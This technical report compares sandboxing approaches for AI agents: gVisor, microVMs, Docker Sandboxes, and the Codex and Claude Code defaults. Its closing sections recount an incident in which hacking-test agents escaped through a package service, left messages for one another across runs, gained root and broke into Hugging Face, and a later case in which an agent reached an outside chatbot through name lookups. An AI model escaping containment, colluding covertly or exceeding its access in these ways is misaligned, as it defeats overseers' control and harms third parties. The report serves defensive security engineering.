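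Code inside gVisor should be unable to reach Copy Fail, the 2026 flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface, because the Sentry doesn't pass on such specialised interfaces. But gVisor offers little protection against hardware side channels, in which secrets leak from one program to another through the behaviour of a processor they share. It also relies on the host's control groups for resource limits.

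### Virtual machines

A program in a virtual machine makes its system calls to a guest kernel that belongs to that machine alone. A host program called the virtual machine monitor gives the guest kernel simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. The hypervisor, which on Linux is a part of the host kernel called KVM, confines the guest to its own memory.

A flaw in the guest kernel gives an attacker control of the guest only. To reach the host, the attacker must then exploit the monitor or the hypervisor. Firecracker, AWS's open-source monitor, has few devices to attack. At launch, it had a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Later versions added others, including the vsock channel that Tracekit Box uses. An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process is still restricted by a seccomp filter and any further confinement the operator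 has set up. An attacker who exploits a flaw in KVM would bypass both, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

Kata Containers runs containers in small virtual machines but works with ordinary container tools, so operators can adopt it without changing how they build or start images.

Researchers disagree about whether gVisor isolates a program as well as a virtual machine does. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates it below Kata because the host's kernel still handles some requests. gVisor's developers argue that a virtual machine monitor also makes requests to the host, that device code in the host's kernel can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the monitor often runs without its own sandbox. Their argument is fair for a carelessly configured virtual machine but weaker for Firecracker, which has few devices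 and filters its own system calls.

Neither approach is unbreakable. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped virtual machines as well as containers through misconfigurations and software bugs, and earlier research that found flaws in gVisor's network code.

### A private Docker engine

Docker Sandboxes lets an agent use Docker without access to the host's Docker socket, because Docker installs a separate Docker Engine in each agent's microVM. When the agent asks for an image to test its app, the following happens:

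1. The agent runs the usual build command, and the Docker client sends the request to the engine inside the microVM.
2. If the engine needs a base image, it downloads it through the proxy on the host, which applies the network policy.
3. The engine builds the image and starts a container from it, using the microVM's kernel and disk.
4. The agent tests the app in that container. The host's own Docker daemon takes no part and doesn't list the container.

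The agent can still ask this engine to mount the machine's whole file system in a container, or to start a container in privileged mode. If the host's daemon carried out either request, the agent would gain root's power over the host. When the microVM's engine does so, the agent gains control of the microVM's files and devices, which it could already control because Docker lets it use sudo there. This engine has no authority on the host, so it is no longer useful to the agent as a confused deputy.

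By default, the sandbox still shares the user's project folder, and the agent edits files there directly. If one of those files is a hard link (a second name for a file stored elsewhere on the disk), the agent can change that other file too, and Docker's file policies don't prevent this. Changes to Git hooks, the scripts that run when the user commits code, don't appear in Git's ordinary list of changes. In clone mode, the agent gets a read-only view of the repository and edits a private copy, and its work reaches the host only when the user fetches it. A user can also create a sandbox with no shared project folder.

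The optional skills store is also shared. Docker's documentation lists the default as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so a user who wants it read-only should set this explicitly. Programs in the sandbox can also request signatures from the host's SSH agent unless the user turns off forwarding. They can write text to the host's clipboard, so a user might paste a command that an attacker chose.

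Docker Sandboxes keeps a sandbox's installed packages and images across restarts until the user deletes the sandbox. Someone who uses it for disposable analysis workers therefore has to delete the sandbox after each job.

### What a separate kernel costs

Starting a virtual machine takes longer than starting a container, though rarely long enough to matter for an agent. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed the start of a complete container at 0.57 seconds with Docker, 0.68 with gVisor, 1.9 with Kata and 2.4 with Firecracker. The paper presents a competing product, Edera, so its figures for rivals deserve some caution. When Firecracker launched, AWS reported a start time of under 125 milliseconds on an i3.metal server, but that covers only the virtual machine, without the container. In Huang and colleagues' sample of 10,000 microVMs, half ran for more than 15.5 minutes, and a start of 2.4 seconds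 is under 0.3% of that. A platform that needs faster starts can restore a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted. *Aquifer* (2026) calls this the main remedy for slow starts, because each new machine needs its own virtual processors and devices.

Memory is the larger overhead. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. Its servers average about 1.6 terabytes of memory, which allows roughly 0.5 gigabytes per container and 2 gigabytes per microVM. The separate kernel accounts for only part of this difference, because DeepSeek uses microVMs for different work, such as security tasks and operating a computer through its screen.

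Much of the difference arises because the host and each guest may cache separate copies of the same file, and because a guest doesn't automatically return memory it has finished with. Huang and colleagues cut peak memory use by 40.2% by letting microVMs share one cached copy of read-only files, but brief peaks in processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Their test servers had two 96-core AMD EPYC 9655 processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory.

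*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes another way to recover memory. An agent's harness is nearly idle while it waits for the model, then may start a compiler that needs several gigabytes for a minute. The host can't distinguish memory the harness will need again from memory the finished compiler used. Tide keeps the two in separate regions, so the host can discard the compiler's memory and move the idle harness's memory to disk. On a server with an Intel Xeon Gold 5317 processor and 256 gigabytes of memory, this reduced the memory that three coding harnesses held in Firecracker by 34% to 45%, and the harnesses took 1% to 5% longer. The tests used six tasks and one recorded run of each per harness, so savings on other work could differ.

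gVisor needs little extra memory, but it slows down programs that make many system calls. gVisor (2021) put the overhead of each call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 in ordinary Linux. A million calls would therefore add about 0.73 seconds of overhead. Calculations that make no system calls run at full speed. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents*, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice. A coding agent that compiles a large project might.

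File benchmarks for gVisor are hard to trust. gVisor's *Performance Guide* uses an old version of Debian and a slow method of intercepting system calls that the gVisor project no longer recommends for most users. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) found gVisor five to six times faster than an ordinary container, rather than slower. An extra layer of software can't make a disk faster, so the test probably measured data that gVisor had cached in memory.

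gVisor has another possible cost, which is that some software may not run correctly on a reimplemented kernel. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding test cases both in ordinary containers and in gVisor. Ordinary containers gave the correct result in 86.78% of cases and gVisor in 85.18%. After Tencent's engineers fixed the problems they found, gVisor reached 86.91%. In one of these problems, a difference in a single system call made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing. The final figure comes from the same cases the engineers used to find the faults, so unfamiliar software may still run into others. But the original gap was already small.

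People also have to be willing to use a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 currently ran them in a sandbox, while 35 never had. Current and former sandbox users most often complained about network connections, setting up their tools again and sharing files. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own contacts, many of them in security, so the share of all users who sandbox their agents could well be lower. Prasakis then built a microVM sandbox for macOS and compared it with four others on 23 convenience features. It tied with Docker Sandboxes at 19, though he had designed both the sandbox and the tests around the same complaints.

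### ClawLess's comparison and design

Lu and colleagues compare four types of container in their paper on ClawLess. In this comparison, compatibility means how well existing software runs, interoperability means how easily the agent can work with the host, and deployability means how easily an operator can install the system.

| Type and example | Compatibility | Interoperability | Deployability | Security |
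|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard container (Docker) | High | High | High | Low |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | High | High | High | High |
| Virtual machine (Kata) | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Confidential container (CoCo) | Low | Low | Low | Highest |

These ratings are judgements, and other evidence supports some better than others. Tencent's tests support gVisor's high compatibility rating. The low rating for deploying virtual machines depends on who is deploying them. Lu and colleagues say the privileges that virtual machines require are infeasible in the cloud. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while they say microVMs need a physical server. But cloud providers have physical servers, and Wu and colleagues note that agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore already use microVMs.

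The top security rating, given to confidential containers, is also questionable. A confidential container runs in a protected area of the processor that the host can't read. This mainly protects the guest from an untrusted host, but an agent's operator needs to protect the host from the guest.

ClawLess itself builds on a user-space kernel such as gVisor. An operator writes rules about which files, processes, network connections and devices each part of the system may read, write, add to, execute or merely refer to. An agent might be allowed to refer to a password file, for example, without reading it. The system has three levels of trust: the monitor that enforces the rules, the agent, and an inner sandbox for scripts the agent downloads. For every item *e*, the permissions *P* must satisfy

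P(*e*, sandbox) ⊆ P(*e*, agent) ⊆ P(*e*, monitor),

so a downloaded script can never do more than the agent that runs it. As in Progent, a solver checks the rules for contradictions of this kind before the agent starts. ClawLess then translates them into checks on individual system calls, which small programs loaded into the kernel carry out. A rule can also depend on what has already happened, so the agent may lose its outgoing connections once it has read a sensitive file.

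Lu and colleagues report no measurements of ClawLess's speed and no attacks against it. They also assume that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws, which they acknowledge is never true in practice. The gVisor project warns that when software inspects a system call and then lets it proceed, another thread may change the call's arguments in between. ClawLess inspects arguments as a call begins, so it may need protection against this.

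### Trusted code on one's own machine

A rootless container is enough when a developer runs code that people have reviewed, on a machine nobody else uses. The main danger in that case is a mistake, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, and a container that shares only the project folder limits the damage. A bug like the one in DeepSeek's example could crash the computer, but the developer would need to do little more than restart it.

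Few coding agents stay in this category for long. An agent that reads web pages or installs unfamiliar packages may follow instructions or run code written by strangers, even if the project is trustworthy.

### Untrusted code from one user

Suppose the developer asks an agent to build and test a stranger's repository on a computer that also holds personal files and saved logins. A rootless container isn't enough, because a kernel flaw like those disclosed in 2026 could expose everything on the computer. A microVM with a private copy of the repository is a better choice, and gVisor is a reasonable alternative on a Linux machine that can't run virtual machines. *Sandboxing and AI* (Kingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey of the available tools, concludes that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents.

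Rootless containers can be enough if the developer rents a virtual machine for a single job and keeps no keys or other work on it, because the agent then has, in effect, its own kernel. An attacker who exploited that kernel would gain only a machine the developer is about to delete.

On a Mac, Docker containers also run in a virtual machine, because macOS has no Linux kernel. This partly protects the Mac, but all the containers normally share the same virtual machine, and any project folder mounted in it remains exposed.

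### Many users on one host

Rootless containers aren't enough when customers who don't trust each other share a server. As *Aquifer* points out, one vulnerability in a shared kernel can compromise all of them. Each customer needs a separate microVM or gVisor sandbox. Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, lets operators choose gVisor or Kata, but users then have to connect through a separate router instead of forwarding ports directly.

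Each customer, rather than each agent, can have its own kernel. A company that runs 50 agents on its own code could put them in rootless containers inside one virtual machine and save much of the memory that 50 microVMs would need. Code that escaped one container could then reach the company's other agents but shouldn't reach another customer. This arrangement works only if the company accepts that risk, so agents with access to different secrets should still have separate virtual machines.

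Side channels need separate defenses. According to gVisor, one virtual machine may be able to exploit a processor flaw to read data from another running on the same physical core. The operator has to install the processor maker's updates, and can also avoid running two customers' workloads on one core at the same time.

### Models tested for hacking ability

In a test of hacking ability, the model is told to find and exploit flaws, so the tester has to expect attacks on the sandbox, including accidental ones. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine but ran its attack commands in its own container, crashing the kernel the container was running on. Rootless containers are unsuitable as the outer boundary for such tests. The tester should use virtual machines on dedicated servers, with the monitoring outside them.

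A tester can also combine the two kinds of kernel by running gVisor inside a virtual machine. An attacker then has to defeat the Sentry and the restrictions around it, take over the guest kernel, and break out through the monitor or hypervisor. Kingscote prefers such nested layers, with constant monitoring, and argues that these tests need a set of security systems rather than a single sandbox.

Airlock goes further by assuming the agent may take over its own machine and even the host. Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor, which holds the policy, credentials and logs, in another. The processor and its firmware keep the two apart and keep the host out of both. The agent's machine has no disk or network card of its own, so every file operation and connection must go through the supervisor's machine. Here the confidential hardware does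 help contain the agent, because it protects the software that enforces the rules.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a prototype on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board that approximates the performance overhead of the Arm hardware the design requires. File performance and latency for short network messages worsened by less than 15%, while throughput for large transfers fell by 51% to 70%. They didn't test whether a capable model could break out. Their guarantees don't cover misuse of permitted services, so a tester still has to secure every package mirror and model server that the agent can reach through the supervisor.

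## What do agent systems do in practice, and which layers have failed?

Most publicly available agent projects don't run the agent's commands in a container, let alone a microVM. Two studies from 2026 used source code to examine how developers build agents. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 70 projects of many kinds, and *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined 13 open-source coding agents in more detail.

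### How projects confine the agent's commands

Hu's list of projects, fixed in March 2026, contains 67 open-source repositories and three projects that Hu assessed from other public material. Language models helped search the code, and people made the final classifications. In a check of 15 projects, the reviewers agreed on 94% of the entries before discussing the rest.

Of the 70 projects, 17% run commands directly on the host, and 45% run them in a separate process, which normally keeps the permissions of the user who started it. Another 31% use containers, and the remaining 7% use WebAssembly, a format for programs that run inside a restricted environment. Two projects in five keep no record of security events, and only one in twenty keeps a record designed to reveal tampering.

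These are percentages of projects, not users, so a hobbyist's experiment counts as much as a product with millions of installations. Sixteen of the projects are variants of, or related to, the personal assistant OpenClaw, so a design they share may count several times.

Rombaut worked alone, with help from language models, and tied each finding to specific lines in a pinned version of the code. The 13 agents confine their commands in very different ways.

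| What separates the agent's commands from the host | Agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
| A new shell process for each command | mini-swe-agent |
| A sandbox built from operating system features | Codex CLI |
| A Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Saved copies of the project's files, for undoing changes | Cline |
| File edits held in memory and not written to disk | Moatless Tools |
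| Not applicable, as the model never runs commands of its own | Agentless |

Developers built all five Docker-based agents mainly to solve SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Such agents work through many tasks unsupervised, and Rombaut considers running them without a sandbox unacceptable. Interactive tools can rely more on the developer using them. Aider relies on its user most, since the user chooses the files and reviews every proposed change. Rombaut's comparison doesn't distinguish rootful from rootless Docker, so readers can't tell from it how many of the five agents depend on a root daemon.

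In OpenHands, a controller on the host manages the agent and sends each action over HTTP to a small server inside the container, which carries it out. The other Docker-based agents start commands in the container directly from outside. OpenHands' design gives the host and container a defined interface, much like the channel between an analysis worker and its orchestrator. But the server shares its container with the agent's commands, so a hijacked command might tamper with it, and the controller should treat its replies as untrusted.

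Cline saves copies of the project so that a user can undo a bad edit. These copies can't undo a deleted database or a sent email, and they don't limit what the agent can do.

Two of the Docker-based agents also restrict tools by stage. In AutoCodeRover, the model that looks for the fault has eight tools, all for searching or reading, and a separate stage writes the repair without these tools. In Prometheus, the step that checks a repair can only run commands, while the step that writes a test for the bug can only read files. This applies least privilege within a single task, but a step that can run any command can still use the whole container.

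### Does isolation bring better policy?

Hu found a policy engine, software that checks actions against rules, in every project that uses containers and in 23% of the others. Hu describes this as a correlation and doesn't claim that adopting containers leads developers to write better policies.

A third factor could explain the pattern. A company selling to banks has reason to provide both containers and a policy engine, while someone writing a personal assistant over a weekend may provide neither. Or a team that already cares about policy could add containers later. Hu looked at each project at only one moment and so can't tell which came first. A project with a policy engine might also have rules that allow nearly everything.

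Among Rombaut's agents, Gemini CLI has configurable rules that allow a tool, block it or require the user's approval. OpenCode has a similar system, and neither uses a container. The five Docker-based agents rely on the container as their main protection. Four of those five aren't in Hu's sample, and including more agents like them might have lowered the 100% figure.

Hu's measures of the pattern's strength are also inconsistent. "Support" is the share of all projects that have both features, and "lift" compares that share with what chance would produce:

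lift = P(container and policy) / (P(container) × P(policy)).

Hu gives a support of 0.89 and a lift of 3.4. Support can't exceed 0.31, because only 31% of the projects use containers. From the published percentages, the share of projects with a policy engine is about 0.31 + 0.23 × 0.69 = 0.47, which makes the lift 0.31 / (0.31 × 0.47), or about 2.1. A broader definition of isolation couldn't make both figures correct, because a support of 0.89 would limit the lift to about 1.1. The association probably exists, but it looks weaker than it does in Hu's summary.

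### What Codex and Claude Code do by default

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run on the developer's own machine and sandbox commands with operating system features instead of Docker. Both use Seatbelt on Apple's macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, where it gives a process a restricted view of the system without needing root. Neither sandbox needs a root daemon, so both avoid the weaknesses of rootful Docker, but the agent's commands still use the host's kernel.

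According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, Codex starts with network access off and a sandbox that typically limits it to the current project. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles. One allows only reading, another also allows writing in the project and in temporary folders, and the third, "danger-full-access", removes the local sandbox restrictions.

A separate approval policy sets when Codex needs approval to act. Under the setting that OpenAI describes as lower-risk for local automation, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it. The user reviews these requests by default, but can have a second model review eligible ones. The user can also remove both the sandbox boundary and the approval prompts by combining full access with a policy of never asking.

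OpenAI's own staff work under tighter rules. Their configuration doesn't permit the full-access mode. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web pages come from OpenAI's stored copies. The reviewing model handles eligible approvals in place of a person, but the boundary stays the same.

Claude Code's sandbox was optional in the documentation Anthropic published in May 2026, and users ran `/sandbox` to open a panel and choose a mode. Anthropic says sandboxed commands can read and write in the current folder but can't modify files outside it. That rule doesn't restrict reading outside the folder, so a developer who keeps keys elsewhere on the disk should check what the agent can read and deny it access to the keys' paths.

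The network rules work through a proxy outside the sandbox. As Anthropic describes them, commands can contact only approved domains, and a request for a new domain prompts the user. Unlike patterns that match a command's text, these limits also apply to any script or program the command starts.

Anthropic presents the sandbox partly as a way to relieve approval fatigue, since a user who sets the boundary beforehand doesn't have to approve each command inside it. But the boundary covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's built-in tools, the outside tool servers a user connects, and hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) all operate outside it. To put them behind the same boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a sandbox or container. Codex has a similar gap for connected tools, as Bolin noted.

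Users can also believe a sandbox is running when it isn't. Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages on Linux, and Anthropic recommends testing it by having Claude try to create a file outside the permitted folders. If that command fails, Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox, and if the user agrees, the result no longer shows whether the sandbox works. Claude may make the same request during ordinary work, and a tired user may approve it as readily as any other prompt, letting the command run outside the sandbox.

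Anthropic uses stronger boundaries for Claude.ai and Claude Cowork than for its coding tool, which works directly on a developer's files. Willison's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the Claude.ai website runs code in gVisor and that Cowork, a desktop product, uses a full virtual machine. Developers presumably accept the coding tool's weaker boundary because they want the agent to use the compilers and settings already on their machine.

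### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, containers, network rules and a package service failed together at OpenAI. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it ran them without its product safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container and no direct internet access. The runs got software packages from a shared internal service, which could reach the internet to download them. Many of the runs also shared one credential for that service.

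Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service and reached the internet through it. Looking for answers to the test, they then used credentials that people had left exposed online, and further flaws, to break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Separating the containers provided little protection once the runs shared a service. Agents reached the internet on July 8, a day before OpenAI's first recorded case of an agent gaining root on the virtual machine beneath its container. Even root on the virtual machine did not give direct access to the internet. When a second agent with root tried to connect, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, and that agent also went through the package service. The network controls worked as intended, but the package service gave agents a way around them.

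The shared credential also granted more access than the job required. Agents needed to download packages, but the credential also allowed them to store files. Beginning in May, agents used this permission to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any flaw, so supposedly separate runs could share discoveries. A read-only credential for each run would have closed this particular channel and made it easier to trace each request to its source.

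OpenAI's repair in early July addressed the routes the company knew about. After heavy agent traffic brought the service down, staff found evidence of a compromise, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The sandboxes could still reach the rebuilt service, and the service could still reach the internet, so one more unknown flaw was enough to let agents out.

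Monitoring had produced warnings before this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to agents moving through the network via the package service and decided the test didn't need to stop. A different team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Better detection alone wouldn't have fixed this, because someone also needed clear authority and a rule to halt the run.

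Hugging Face's system had a separate weakness. Its workers opened datasets that anyone could upload. Disposable workers should handle such untrusted material, but these workers also had access to production credentials. Agents that took control of a worker could use those credentials to reach other systems, and in under 13 hours they went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters. The same flaw would have exposed much less if the worker had held no useful credentials.

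### What OpenAI changed, and what rootless mode would have added

OpenAI first responded by requiring a microVM for every run in the affected environment and cutting off outbound network access. It later removed the package service from that environment. Its longer-term design has three main parts, and switching to rootless containers would not have supplied any of them.

| OpenAI's change | What it protects against | Would rootless containers have supplied it? |
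|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | An attack on a kernel that the agent shares with other work | No, because rootless containers share the host's kernel |
| Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster | A single fault that opens a route out | No, because rootless mode doesn't decide which destinations the cluster permits |
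| Supporting services that OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces | A trusted service that becomes a less protected route | No, because the service keeps its own connections and permissions |

Rootless mode might have helped when the two agents gained root on the virtual machine, but OpenAI doesn't say how they did it. If they used a fault in the container software, rootless mode could have limited them to an ordinary account. It would have done little against a kernel flaw. In either case, the agents could still have reached the internet through the package service.

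In a later stage of the incident, on July 19, agents used CVE-2026-53362, the kernel networking flaw described earlier, to get from a package service container to root on its host machine. Rootless mode would have been a poor defence here, because it depends on the user namespaces that Red Hat's workaround turns off. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* similarly argues that kernel flaws defeat containers and that adding user namespaces may make matters worse. Installing the kernel update would have closed this route, and running the service in a separate virtual machine would have limited what an attacker gained from it.

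The Stack reports that OpenAI preferred microVMs to gVisor because an attacker might take over gVisor and then attack the host from there. That is a sensible choice for testing models' hacking ability, but it wouldn't have stopped the first escape, because an agent in a flawless microVM could have sent the same requests to the same package service.

The changes to services and networks therefore address what happened more directly. OpenAI now blocks high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except for a service that supplies stored copies of pages for particular workflows. It also prevents a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The drawback of these restrictions is that somebody must decide in advance which packages and pages a task will need. OpenAI describes how the new design should behave when one part fails, but it hasn't published results from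 attacks on the finished system.

### A failure of segregation, or a limit of sandboxes?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, takes up the question the incident raised. He aims mainly to assess other people's arguments, and his account of the events supports both sides.

On one reading, this was an ordinary failure to keep systems apart. Untrusted code could reach a package service that had internet access. Separate runs shared a credential that had more permissions than they needed, and workers that opened strangers' files had production keys nearby. Green adds that OpenAI's team saw the agents' messages in May and did nothing, and that it rebuilt the package service without patching a known flaw in the Linux kernel. Security engineers have had remedies for all these problems for decades, and OpenAI concludes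 that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication remain as important as ever. The earlier incidents at Anthropic also fit this reading, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

The other reading emphasizes how quickly the agents found the gaps. They discovered flaws that neither OpenAI nor the makers of the package service knew about, combined them, and escaped again the day after testing resumed. A useful sandbox nearly always needs some outside service, if only to reach the model, and any such service may contain more unknown flaws. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, sees no guarantee that future models won't find such flaws too, and expects more incidents like this.

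OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the events a "warning shot". The company's technical report advises that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It recommends several independent layers, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them, and includes monitoring and model training in the defence.

OpenAI has some evidence that measures outside the sandbox matter. In a new test based on the same hacking tasks, running models with the instructions and harness of a released product could make attacks on the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. The results are preliminary, and a company that runs thousands of tests would still see some attempts. Task design also mattered. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.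 Agents that could report a task as impossible and stop would have had less reason to look for a way out.

The first reading explains this incident better. The agents left by a route that OpenAI had built and connected to the internet, so their success isn't evidence that they could have escaped a sandbox that had no such route. But the second reading is the safer basis for planning. A human attacker might have taken weeks to find each gap in the old arrangement, or never looked, whereas many persistent agents searched it at once and shared what they found. All operators make occasional configuration mistakes, and they now have less time to notice and correct them.

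Green also mentions the September 2026 case, described earlier, in which an agent used name lookups to contact an outside chatbot, after which OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model. Name lookup is another supporting service that designers tend to leave open because almost every program uses it. The case can be read as another failure of segregation, since a sandbox with no internet access rarely needs to look up outside names, or equally as evidence that agents will keep finding services that nobody thought to close.
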